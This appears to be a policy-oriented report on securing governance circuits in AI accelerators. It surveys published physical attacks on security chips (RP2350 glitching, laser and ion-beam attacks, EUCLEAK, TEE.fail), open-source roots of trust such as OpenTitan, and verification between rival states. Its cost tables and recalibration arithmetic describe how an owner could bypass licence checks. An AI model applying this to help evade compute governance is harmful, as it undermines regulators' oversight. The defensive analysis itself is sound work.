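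Even without a leak, an attacker could recalibrate a crossbar quickly. Because the crossbar is linear, applying a voltage to one column at a time reveals every cell in that column. Repeating this 100 times for each of 256 columns, to reduce the noise tenfold, would take 25,600 measurements, or about 0.03 seconds at a microsecond each. Scrambling the rows or adding hidden corrections would not help much, because the same measurements would reveal any fixed linear change. An attacker who has connected a substitute companion well enough to run the array already has the connections needed to calibrate it.

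Photonic chips should take longer to recalibrate. A common design for mixing 64 channels of light uses 2,016 interferometers, small circuits that split and recombine the light, with up to two adjustable settings each. At 50 one-millisecond readings per setting, the measurements would take over three minutes. In practice the task would be harder, because many chips tune the light with heaters that also warm neighbouring interferometers. Working out a reliable procedure could take skilled engineers months. But the same procedure would work for every chip of that design, so Petrie and Aarne's objection applies here as much as it does to firmware. If the tuning software leaked once, any owner could recalibrate any chip of that design.

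Resistive memory cells drift slowly over time and photonic circuits respond to temperature, so a stolen table may go out of date within weeks or months. But these changes also mean the chip needs regular recalibration in the field, so every companion must contain the tuning software, which an attacker can try to extract.

The accelerator may also work well enough without the calibration data. If uncorrected cells have random errors of about 5 per cent, the result of a multiplication is typically off by about 5 per cent too, which some neural networks tolerate. An owner could also continue training a network on the uncalibrated chip until the network compensated for the errors. Losing the data would be a greater problem for scientific calculations, or for photonic designs in which small phase errors build up from one stage to the next.

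Calibration unique to each chip therefore resolves the objection about leaked data, provided that nobody keeps a central copy, but anyone who can repeat the measurements can still use the accelerator. Such calibration would be a useful extra obstacle on a photonic die that has no room for a digital lock. On an analog die with transistors, the lock is better, because a few hundred test inputs can expose a crossbar's errors but reveal almost nothing about a sound cipher's key.

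## Attacks by the chip's owner: the RP2350 challenge and certified security chips

Digital locks, licence checks and stored keys are all held by the person they restrict. Most consumer security chips protect an honest owner from a thief, who usually has one device and must finish before the victim notices and cancels its keys. An owner who wants to defeat a governance circuit has no deadline and can buy dozens of identical chips, ruin some while learning, control every input and the power supply, and then profit from each chip unlocked.

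The physical attacks fall into three groups. Fault injection forces an error in a running chip. Side-channel analysis recovers the chip's key from signals that leak during normal operation. Invasive probing means opening the package and reading wires or memory cells directly, for example with fine needles or an ion beam.

### The RP2350 challenge

The best public evidence on the cost of such attacks comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller that the British computer maker Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. It sells for about a dollar and is reportedly made on a 40 nm process. Secure boot makes the chip reject any program without a valid signature. Glitch detectors halt it when the supply voltage jumps, and a small coprocessor adds extra checks to critical start-up code.

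Hardware-security specialists Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn tested the design before launch, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*. The company then offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret number from a locked chip. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of December. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced in January 2025 that four independent entries had succeeded. The company paid the full $20,000 for each. Roth's firm, Hextree, had found a fifth attack under a separate contract.

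*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks. The table combines its results with cost estimates from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and shows which attacks A4, a later version of the chip, was meant to stop. The ion-beam estimate includes a hired operator. The other estimates cover only equipment, so they leave out labor such as the several months Muench worked on his entry.

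| Method | Result | Rough cost | Fixed in A4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance (Cullen) | Reopened a disabled debugging port | Well under $1,000 | Yes |
| Voltage disturbance (Muench) | Ran unsigned code | Relatively inexpensive equipment | Yes |
| Laser (Courdesses) | Ran unsigned code | Under €1,000, home-built | Yes |
| Ion beam (IOActive) | Partly read the stored secret | $400 to $600 an hour for several days | No |
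| Electromagnetic pulse (Hextree) | Read protected memory | No estimate | Yes |

The glitch detectors helped less than Raspberry Pi had hoped. Even at their highest sensitivity, they missed enough voltage disturbances to leave attacks feasible. They also did not respond to electromagnetic pulses or lasers, which affect only a small part of the chip. Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had also overestimated the cost of laser attacks and the difficulty of causing several errors in a row.

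The ion-beam attack is the most relevant to stored keys, because it reads antifuses, the memory Petrie suggests for his keyed licensing block. IOActive could tell whether a pair of neighbouring bits contained at least one 1, but not which bits were 1. If a random 128-bit key filled 64 such pairs, on average 16 would read as zero, revealing both bits, and the other 48 would each leave three possibilities. That leaves 3<sup>48</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>, possible keys instead of 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, few enough that a state with specialised machines could plausibly search them all.

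Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit beside its opposite, so that every pair gives the same reading. This doubles the memory needed, which is trivial for a key. It also recommends storing a larger block of data and deriving the key from all of it, in case an attacker learns to read the bits separately.

### The revised chip

The A4 version went on sale on 29 July 2025 (CNX Software, *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs*, 2025), about seven months after the contest closed. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers changed only the metal layers, which hold the wiring and the permanent start-up code. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold chips. By then, it had already sold more than half a million boards from the RP2350's main product line.

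Customers could block two of the attacks on existing chips by changing settings, though one of the changes disables updates over USB. An honest customer has good reason to make these changes, but the owner of a governed accelerator would leave the settings alone, so the chipmaker would have to set them permanently before sale.

The revision did not end the attacks. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used a laser to recover a test secret from an A4 chip. The equipment cost about $250,000, and exposing the silicon required destructive preparation. Once Plin had calibrated the laser, regaining access to the debugging port took as little as five seconds.

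Plin used professional equipment on a single chip, and nobody has established how cheaply someone could do the same work, so the revision did not necessarily make attacks 250 times as expensive. Firmware can't fully prevent the attack. The chip keeps eight copies of the setting that disables debugging, but the circuitry that acts on the setting lacks the same protection. Plin recommends extending the redundancy from the stored setting to the final control.

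Governance circuits could easily have the same weakness. Two copies of a licence check add little security if both feed one wire that controls one switch. A better design would give each copy its own switch and make the accelerator depend on both.

### A second challenge and the limits of masking

Raspberry Pi launched another $20,000 challenge with the A4 chip, this time for a side-channel attack on its encryption software. The software uses masking, which splits each secret value into random parts. A secret *x* might become three shares, *a*, *b* and *c*, such that *x* = *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. One share reveals nothing about *x*, so an attacker has to combine faint signals from all three. This also combines their noise, so the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of shares.

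The challenge had no winner after almost six months, so the organisers made it easier by removing one of the software's protections, the random order of memory accesses, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The challenge still had no winner in early September 2026.

In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, Tattikota and Immler (2026) then reported recovering every byte of a test key. A typical byte took about 1.1 million recordings, or about five hours at their rate of 59 a second. They suspect that the software weakened the masking by reusing the third share for many values instead of choosing a new one for each. They attacked the easier version of the challenge but expect the method to work on the full one with some extra processing.

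The organisers have not endorsed this result. They wanted Tattikota and Immler's software as a condition of winning, but the two refused and offered a supervised inspection instead. The organisers later said they had received several entries.

Tattikota and Immler also criticise how the software's developers tested it, apparently with a popular low-cost instrument that samples too slowly to measure this chip properly. A regulator that accepted a chipmaker's own test results would need to know what equipment produced them, because poor measurements can miss a leak.

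### What certification missed

Certification is meant to provide that stronger testing. Bank cards, passports and login tokens often contain a secure element, a small chip that stores keys and signs messages. Accredited laboratories test these chips by attacking them under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The German company Infineon is one of the largest suppliers. According to Infineon's description in the slides for Roche's talk on *EUCLEAK*, chips in its SLE 78 family have two processors that check each other, and they keep data encrypted even during calculations.

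Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that the time taken by one step in Infineon's signing software depended on secret numbers. With a few minutes of physical access, he could record enough electromagnetic emissions to work out the private key. The calculation took about 24 hours, and he expected better software to reduce it to under an hour. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

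Certification still seems to have had some value. Roche needed specialised equipment and a long study of a similar card that he could program himself, whereas two of the RP2350 winners opened their chip with a cheap voltage disturbance. His attack worked because the evaluators had missed an error in a software library, not because the hardware defences against faults failed. Every product that used the library inherited the error. In 2021 Roche's company, NinjaLab, had found a comparable weakness in older certified chips from NXP, though exploiting that one took about ten hours of access.

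Infineon had a patch when Roche published his work in September 2024, but NinjaLab said that, as far as it knew, the patch had not yet passed certification. heise online's *EUCLEAK* later reported that Germany's information-security agency had certified three Infineon products with updated software. Yubico, which makes the login token that Roche attacked, had already moved new tokens to its own signing software, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* noted that owners of older tokens could not update them.

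Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) gave the problem a moderate severity score of 4.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker would need to possess the token. That is reasonable for a login token, but the owner of a governed accelerator always possesses the chip. If the accelerator used the same flawed software for attestation, its owner could copy the key to another chip. Petrie's basic licence check would not have this problem, because it stores no secret.

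### Whether old processes help the attacker

Larger features make some attacks easier. An infrared laser can reach the gates through the back of a chip, but it can be focused only to a spot about 1 micrometre wide, or just under 1 square micrometre in area. At 180 nm, each gate occupies about 10 square micrometres, so the laser can hit part of a single gate. On the Bochum team's 28 nm chip, the average cell covered only about 0.65 square micrometres, so the same spot would often disturb several cells at once. This makes the errors harder to control, but attacks are still possible, since Plin could change chosen bits on the RP2350.

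Wider wires are also easier to probe or cut. Signals from older chips tend to be stronger because these chips run at higher voltages, and the energy used to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage. A 180 nm circuit typically runs at 1.8 volts and a 28 nm circuit at about 0.9, so from the voltage difference alone, each switch uses about four times as much energy in the older circuit.

Some flaws have little to do with feature size. Roche lists affected Infineon chip families at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, which shared the faulty software, so the newer processes gave no protection. He also says that 40 nm is now the most common process for smartcards, which suggests that card makers don't regard mature nodes as a barrier to high security.

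In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys from recent Intel server processors. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to record traffic between the processor and its memory. Because that traffic runs outside the processor, the processor's tiny transistors did not protect it. Intel and AMD generally treat this kind of physical access as outside the scope of their protections.

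TEE.fail also shows that if a verifier checks only that a key came from a genuine processor, one stolen key can sign false statements for any number of machines. A governance registry could limit this by tying each key to one declared chip and checking whether the same identity appears in two places.

For a mature-node accelerator, getting the governance circuit's design right therefore seems more important than moving it to a newer process. The main exception is a chip that faces laser attacks or probing by a state, because a 180 nm process gives the attacker a real advantage.

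### What protection costs

Chipmakers rarely publish how much area their defences take up or how much they slow the chip, though open designs such as OpenTitan make these effects easier to study. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both for a governance block.

Duplicating the signature check would take little chip area. Petrie's check has about 9,000 gates, so two copies would take up about 0.18 square millimetres at 180 nm, or 4 per cent of the area of ACCEL's electronic die. A designer could instead run one copy twice, which saves area but doubles the checking time. The extra time hardly matters if the chip needs a new licence only once a day. However, an attacker who can cause the same error twice would defeat a repeated check. Separate copies in different parts of the chip are harder to disturb together.

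Masking needs more logic or more time. Adding two values that are each split into *n* shares takes *n* additions, but multiplying them takes *n*<sup>2</sup> partial products, because every share of one value must be multiplied by every share of the other. With three shares, the multiplying parts of an encryption circuit need about nine times as much logic, or take nine times as long if they reuse the same logic. The circuit also needs a steady supply of random numbers. Signature engines often use a less demanding method that randomises the numbers before the calculation and removes the effect afterwards.

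Any delay in signing can also loosen the distance limit in location verification. A designer might therefore save the strongest protection for operations that use the secret key and leave masking out of the licence check, which uses no secret key.

Sensors are small, but they can shut down a chip when nobody is attacking it. The supply voltage of an AI accelerator may dip when thousands of circuits start working at once, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a skilled attacker may also stop legitimate jobs. The RP2350 results suggest using sensors as an extra obstacle rather than as the main defence.

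Giving each chip its own key takes very little silicon, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. The main expense is creating the keys securely and keeping a registry of the chips.

### Unlocking one chip or ten thousand

The total cost of an attack on *N* chips is *D* + *N·c*, where *D* is the cost of developing it and *c* is the cost of repeating it on each chip. A shared key or a software bypass brings *c* close to zero. Otherwise, both terms matter to an owner with thousands of chips.

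A respin that leaves out the governance circuit would cost about $605,000 at 180 nm and $2.75 million at 28 nm, based on the earlier estimates of $500,000 for engineering and the price of a full mask set. The table compares this with the cost of attacking 10,000 chips. It assumes that reading a key with an ion beam takes three eight-hour days at $500 an hour, and that each key recovery like Roche's takes half an hour of a technician's time at $50 an hour. It excludes the costs of development, computing and failed attempts.

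| Route | Cost per chip | Cost for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ion beam, different key in every chip | $12,000 | $120 million |
| Ion beam, one key shared by all chips | $12,000 once | $12,000 |
| Small add-on circuit that injects the fault | $100 | $1 million |
| Side-channel recording, different key in every chip | $25 | $250,000 |
| Respin at 180 nm | $60.50 | $605,000 |
| Respin at 28 nm | $275 | $2.75 million |

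The $100 figure for the add-on circuit is based on Keysight's upper price for modchips, small boards that hobbyists attach to games consoles to bypass their security. A specialist might spend months designing one, but a less skilled worker could then install thousands of copies.

Whether repeating an attack on thousands of chips is implausible, as Ansari believes, therefore depends on the attack. Ansari's view is convincing for the ion beam, which would cost $120 million, though a state might still pay that if the chips were valuable enough. It is much less convincing for a modchip or a side-channel attack that takes minutes. At half an hour per chip, ten technicians each working 2,000 hours a year could process 10,000 chips in three months.

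A dishonest state that controls the chipmaker and needs 10,000 new chips at 180 nm would not bother with physical attacks, because a respin that leaves out the circuit costs less than fitting $100 modchips. At 28 nm, the modchips are cheaper. An owner without the original design can't order a respin, and a respin doesn't change accelerators already in a data centre.

All five RP2350 attacks needed physical access to the chip, and nobody in the contest found a way in through software alone. But an owner might use a laser to read one chip's hidden firmware, find a programming error in it, and then exploit that error through software on every other chip with the same firmware. Publishing the firmware before the chips are sold would give honest experts a chance to find such errors first.

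A chipmaker can also fix a flaw with a respin. Five new metal masks would cost about $21,000 at 180 nm or $250,000 at 28 nm. Recalling 10,000 accelerators already sold would cost far more, $10 million at $1,000 each, and owners who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to return them. The licensing authority could refuse new licences for the old version, but this would affect only chips whose owners had not already bypassed the check.

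## OpenTitan and other open-source security chips

The signing flaw in Infineon's software went undetected through about 80 evaluations, and outsiders could not read the code. Developers of open-source security chips publish much of the design so that anyone can look for errors. This suits governance circuitry because a regulator, a foreign government and the chip's owner could all study the same circuit. But a published design is evidence about a chip only if someone can show that the foundry built that design, and foundries keep confidential most of the information needed to check this.

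### OpenTitan's route to production

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that Google had used ready-made roots of trust since 2009, but the vendors gave it little or no access to their source code. In 2018 it started OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, with partners including lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the project launched publicly in November 2019, sent its first design for manufacture in November 2023 and had its first validated chips in February 2024. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, began production a year later. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebook laptops containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to use it in its data centres later that year.

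The project therefore took more than six years from launch to a finished product, longer than the 18 months to four years that Ansari allows for developing governance mechanisms, though a later project could reuse much of the work.

OpenTitan comes in three versions. Earl Grey, the one in Chromebooks, is a separate chip. Darjeeling is a block for use inside a larger chip, and the chip designer Rivos has put it into production. Peppermint, a smaller block for cheap, low-power chips, is still in development.

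### Starting up in stages

OpenNET's Russian-language report *В Chromebook началась интеграция открытых чипов OpenTitan* lists OpenTitan's main parts, including a small processor called Ibex, circuits for encryption and hashing, a coprocessor for signature arithmetic, a random-number generator, protected memory and a key manager.

When the chip powers on, a circuit computes a hash of the start-up code in read-only memory and compares it with a stored value before the processor runs. The start-up code then checks the signature on a second program in flash memory. The second program checks the firmware of whoever controls the chip, and that firmware checks the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the chip does not run that program.

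The key manager can derive a new secret at each stage by a method called DICE. In simplified form,

*K*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *F*(*K<sub>i</sub>*, *H*(*code*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)),

where *K<sub>i</sub>* is the current secret, *H* takes a fingerprint of the next program, and *F* mixes the two irreversibly. If somebody changes the program, the chip derives a different secret and can no longer sign with the key that a verifier expects. A governance scheme could use this for attestation almost unchanged.

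Google promotes OpenTitan's "ownership transfer" feature, which lets a customer take control of the firmware and its update schedule. On a governed accelerator, the customer could use this to install firmware without a licence check. To prevent this, either the regulator would have to control the key that signs this firmware, or the chipmaker would have to permanently disable ownership transfer before sale.

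### From source code to silicon

The OpenTitan partners publish the logic source, test code, documentation and reference firmware. Google reports more than 40,000 tests a night, which exercise over 90 per cent of the code and of the planned functions. That is thorough by industry standards, but the tested parts can still contain errors.

The layout file, the foundry's cell library and some analog blocks are not public. lowRISC also reserves some material for paying members. Its *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) lists this material as full test reports, integration and certification documents, advanced tool settings and a checklist for sending a design to the foundry. A firm can build a chip without joining, but would have to redo some of this work.

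An auditor who wanted to connect the public source to a chip would have to check each step in turn.

| Step | Check | What the auditor needs | Can an outsider do it for OpenTitan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read, simulate and test it | Source and test code | Yes |
| Source to netlist | Prove that both perform the same functions | The final netlist and descriptions of the foundry's cells | No |
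| Netlist to layout | Extract the circuit from the layout and compare | The layout file and design kit | No |
| Layout to silicon | Photograph sample chips and compare | The layout file, chips and a microscope | Only the photographs |

An outsider can complete only the first step. Generating a new netlist from the public source would not help much, because design software can implement the same function with many combinations of gates. The result depends on the cell library, the software version and its settings.

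When a chip's layout isn't published, the usual reason is foundry confidentiality. A design kit reveals details of the manufacturing process, so foundries supply it under a non-disclosure agreement. Flashbots explains that these agreements also cover layout files made with the kit. A chipmaker therefore can't publish its layout even if it designed every circuit itself. Parts licensed from other firms add further restrictions.

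A regulator could get around this problem by having its auditors sign the same agreement. They could check the layout at the chipmaker's office and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file, so that a laboratory could later confirm it was using the approved layout. Everyone else would still have to trust the auditors. For a treaty, each side would need its own auditors, and the foundry would have to accept both sides' auditors.

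A foundry might also agree to partial disclosure, releasing the position, type and visible contacts of each cell in a governance block but not the transistors inside. Outsiders could then repeat most of the Bochum comparison. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the public Bochum dataset similarly pairs its microscope pictures with anonymised layouts at all four nodes.

Without a comparison of this kind, open source offers no protection against the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues used look-alike cells to build a backdoor into Ibex, the processor OpenTitan uses. Their attack starts from a clean design, so someone reading the public code would find nothing wrong.

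### Other open designs

Caliptra is a root of trust that gives data-centre processors, AI accelerators and network chips from different makers a common method of attestation. It began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* notes that an open specification doesn't get a chip certified or into production. The technology company Rambus sells a product that surrounds an unmodified Caliptra core with another processor, protected memory and defences against physical attacks. The core stays open to inspection, but buyers also have to trust Rambus's additions.

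TROPIC01 is a standalone security chip from the Czech company Tropic Square. Tropic Square (2025) announced in February 2025 that the chip was generally available, and the maker of Trezor cryptocurrency wallets has since adopted it. Tropic Square sells the chip without a non-disclosure agreement, but Flashbots classes it as only partly open. In June 2026, Tropic Square published a security advisory about a laser attack on the chip.

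Huang accepted a closed process for the Baochip-1x in return for better hardware. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* explains that he put open processor cores into unused space on a 22 nm chip designed mainly by Crossbar, a memory company. The logic that computes on data is public, but the bus framework, USB interface, clock generator, voltage regulators and input and output pads are closed. Huang compares the closed parts to wires, because data should leave them exactly as it entered, and testers can check that from outside. He concedes that this can't rule out a backdoor. The package leaves the silicon visible for infrared inspection.

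The Baochip die also contains a proprietary Arm processor for Crossbar's own product. Both products are made from one mask set and differ in which processor is switched on. Sharing the mask set made the Baochip affordable, but a governance scheme using this approach would have to show that nobody could switch the disabled processor back on.

A fully open chip needs an open design kit. SkyWater, a US foundry, and IHP, a German research institute with its own production line, both offer one at 130 nm. With either kit, a chipmaker could publish everything from source to layout, and an auditor with open design software could repeat each step. Flashbots warns that open kits often have poor memory blocks, and that a chip made at 130 nm can cost 20 times as much as the same chip at 28 nm and be five to ten times worse in power or speed. These drawbacks matter much less for a small governance block,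 or for an analog accelerator that already uses an old process.

| Design | Node | Foundry | What is open | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, supplied by Nuvoton | Logic source, tests, documentation, firmware | In Chromebooks |
| Caliptra | Chipmaker's choice | Chipmaker's choice | Specification and core logic | Available to chipmakers |
| TROPIC01 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Documentation and much of the design | Full production |
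| Baochip-1x | 22 nm | TSMC | Logic that computes on data, start-up code | First production batches |
| Fully open design | 130 nm | SkyWater or IHP | Everything, including layout | No commercial security chip known |

### Where a chip's key comes from

A chip built from an open design can still contain a compromised key. Many manufacturers use key injection, in which an external machine generates the key and writes it into the chip. Flashbots rejects this method because whoever controls the machine can keep a copy of the key without leaving a trace on the chip.

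The chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise. Flashbots suggests storing the key in memory whose only write connection comes from the random-number generator. An inspector could then confirm from the layout and silicon that no external machine can write a key. This would remove the need to trust the factory's staff with the key, provided the random-number generator is sound. A trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed could leave so few possible keys that an attacker could try them all. The chip also has to block test equipment from reading the key, and the memory has to resist the physical attacks that worked on the RP2350.

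The other option is to derive the key from manufacturing differences with a PUF. This assumes that no factory can make two identical chips, that the differences are unpredictable enough, and that any attempt to measure them destroys the key. The readings vary slightly each time. If 5 per cent of the bits changed, a 256-bit reading would contain about 13 errors on average and would be error-free about once in 500,000 attempts. The chip therefore needs error-correction data, which can reveal something about the key unless the designer includes extra cells. Flashbots favour combining a PUF with a random source, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

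Neither method lets a registry verify which chip a public key belongs to. Flashbots proposes having the chip generate its key when the operator receives the chip, so that nobody earlier in the supply chain can learn the key. In a governance scheme, however, the operator is the main suspect and could register a key generated on an ordinary computer. It would be safer for inspectors to examine the chip, watch it generate its key, record the public half and then seal the package.

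### Programmable logic

A regulator could also put the governance circuit in an FPGA, a chip that the buyer configures after manufacture by loading a file. The foundry doesn't know where on the FPGA the licence check will go, so it can't easily target the wire that carries the check's approval signal. An auditor can generate the file from published source and compare it with the one on the device, and the regulator can fix an error without new masks. Huang's earlier secure device, Precursor, used an FPGA for its processor. The Baochip's main processor descends from that design.

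The same flexibility helps a dishonest owner, who could load a file without the licence check. To prevent this, the FPGA has to accept only authorised files, and the circuit that checks them usually has a closed design. In 2020 researchers in Germany broke this protection in a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs, and the manufacturer could not repair the chips already sold. The foundry could also target the loading circuit, which is in the same place on every device.

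An FPGA needs tens of times more silicon than fixed gates for the same logic, but that matters little for a circuit of 9,000 gates on its own chip. An FPGA would suit a trial, or a few hundred photonic accelerators that already use an FPGA controller. As with any companion die, the accelerator would have to be designed not to work without the FPGA.

### Does openness make a chip safer?

Supporters of open designs expect more errors to be found when more people can inspect a design. In a small example involving the Baochip, a reader of Huang's announcement examined the public source and said that Crossbar's encryption circuit seemed to use a form of masking that researchers had shown in 2005 to be weak. Signals arrive at the gates at slightly different times, which can briefly expose the secret that the masking should hide. Huang had not reviewed that block and thought the reader might well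 be right, and Crossbar later published a response. The reader could not have raised this about a closed chip, but the foundry had already made wafers by the time the reader raised it.

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, has tested OpenTitan chips by attacking them with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026) reports that the work led to several hardening measures. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* adds that the test tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, and its public account gives no attack costs or success rates, so a regulator would want a second laboratory to test the chips.

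Careful reviewers may be scarce even when the code is public. OpenTitan has more than 275 contributors, but most people who contribute to a project don't audit all of it. lowRISC counted 445,000 lines of hardware code in January 2026. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need over a year of full-time work to read all of it once. A governance block should therefore be much smaller than OpenTitan, and a regulator should pay people to review it.

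Publishing the design also helps attackers, who can study the start-up checks, practise on an FPGA copy and plan where to aim a laser. But hiding the design would not stop a capable attacker from finding the target, since Fraunhofer AISEC located the security-critical parts of the chip from the faint light that working transistors emit. As with Mifare Classic, the benefits of openness outweigh the risks, especially between rival states, because each side has to confirm that the other has not hidden a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne make third-party verification a design requirement for the same reason.

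However, certification rules can penalize open designs. Under Common Criteria, a flaw counts as harder to exploit if the attacker first has to discover the design. Huang expects open chips to score worse as a result, which discourages firms that sell to banks and governments. A regulator could remove this penalty by having laboratories assume that every attacker has the full design.

### Could a small firm use one?

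OpenTitan's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to manufacture and sell the design without paying a royalty. It also lets firms keep their changes secret, so a regulator that wanted an open governance block would have to require them to publish their changes.

Area is a much bigger problem on the oldest processes. Earl Grey has 128 kilobytes of main memory. At 180 nm, where a memory cell covers roughly 4.5 square micrometres, this memory alone would take up nearly 5 square millimetres, about as much as ACCEL's whole electronic die. At 40 nm it would take up about 0.3 square millimetres. The full design is therefore plausible for a chip like Mythic's but not for a small 180 nm die.

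The next version, Earl Grey 2, may be harder to fit. It will support signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and these signatures need larger keys and more computation. OpenTitan (2026) expects the die to stay about the same size, partly because of a change of process node, but a firm committed to 180 nm would not get that saving in area.

Peppermint may be a better match. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) schedules its design for the second half of 2026 and its verification for the first half of 2027, but does not give the chip area it will occupy. A firm that needed only a licence check could use Petrie's far smaller circuit and borrow individual OpenTitan parts, such as the random-number generator.

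Moving the logic to another process is fairly routine because the source code describes functions, not particular transistors. Khazraee and colleagues estimate layout labour at 13 cents a gate, so a block of 100,000 gates would cost about $13,000, plus software licences. The harder work is replacing the parts specific to the original process, including the memories, fuses, noise source, clock and voltage sensors. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a method for embedding Earl Grey in larger chips, with several ways of starting up, which could help where the original memory is unavailable. An analog chip firm has an advantage because it already employs people who can design noise sources and sensors. It would still need a specialist laboratory to test the result, since the security of these parts depends on the new silicon as much as on the published code.

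A small foundry could do this work once for all its customers by offering a tested set of fuses, memories and sensors with the open logic. It could also publish the design kit for that block. Flashbots argues that foundries lose little by opening kits for old processes, and a 180 nm process should have few secrets left to protect.

A firm making a few thousand accelerators would find it quickest to buy a finished security chip. TROPIC01 can ship the next day, and the firm would only need to add a small lock that keeps the accelerator from running without the chip. The firm would avoid porting and certifying a root of trust, but inspectors would have to check two chips, and the layout of the purchased one would still be confidential.

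## When rival states must trust the same chip: vintage processors, mixed foundries and the H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less capable chip that Nvidia sells to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let anyone control them remotely (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

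The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) cites China's laws on network security, data security and personal information as the legal grounds, and mentions calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) points to the bill Representative Foster proposed that May. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been the only motive.

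The dispute was never settled on technical grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief argued publicly against building kill switches into chips, while the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. By late 2026 the regulator did not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia had not published a design that would let outsiders rule one out. Meanwhile, the progress of the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's plans for its Fleet Intelligence software had made tracking more likely.

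US officials worry that a location check will be missing or broken, while Chinese officials worry that one is present, or that it does more than its makers admit. Nvidia could hardly have settled the Chinese concern by handing over chips for inspection. The H20 apparently uses the H100's die, which covers 814 square millimetres. At the speed the Bochum team photographed its 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the gates alone, and the H100's features are much finer. Even a perfect match between the chip and its design would not verify the firmware, which Nvidia can change after the sale.

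### A processor older than its purpose

Nuclear arms control has had the same two problems since the late 1980s. Suppose two states agree to dismantle warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would show this but would also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore try to build an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the host can't make it show a false pass.

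Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, observe that about thirty years of work had produced no device that both sides would accept. Most prototypes, including one of their own that ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor, used fairly complex electronics. For their next prototype, they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a MOS 6502 processor designed in the 1970s.

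They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. It is too limited to hide much, with only 4,237 transistors and a speed of about 1 MHz. Its designers also had no reason to sabotage warhead inspections, because nobody had yet thought of using the chip for them. Hobbyists have since photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors, so both sides could compare a chip with a drawing that neither of them made.

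Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards, one to power a standard radiation detector and the other to turn its pulses into numbers. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins. It then compares the count in each bin, *M<sub>i</sub>*, with the count from a trusted reference object, *T<sub>i</sub>*, by calculating

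χ<sup>2</sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*M<sub>i</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>/*T<sub>i</sub>*.

Random variation in the counts would typically give a total of about 11. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at 100, an arbitrary figure that the two states would have to negotiate.

In the test, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for a fake. The results of 150 measurements of each fell into two clearly separate groups. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an inspector to read line by line. But the researchers used small laboratory sources, not nuclear weapons. Even with no errors in 150 trials, the true error rate for either object could be as high as about 2 per cent.

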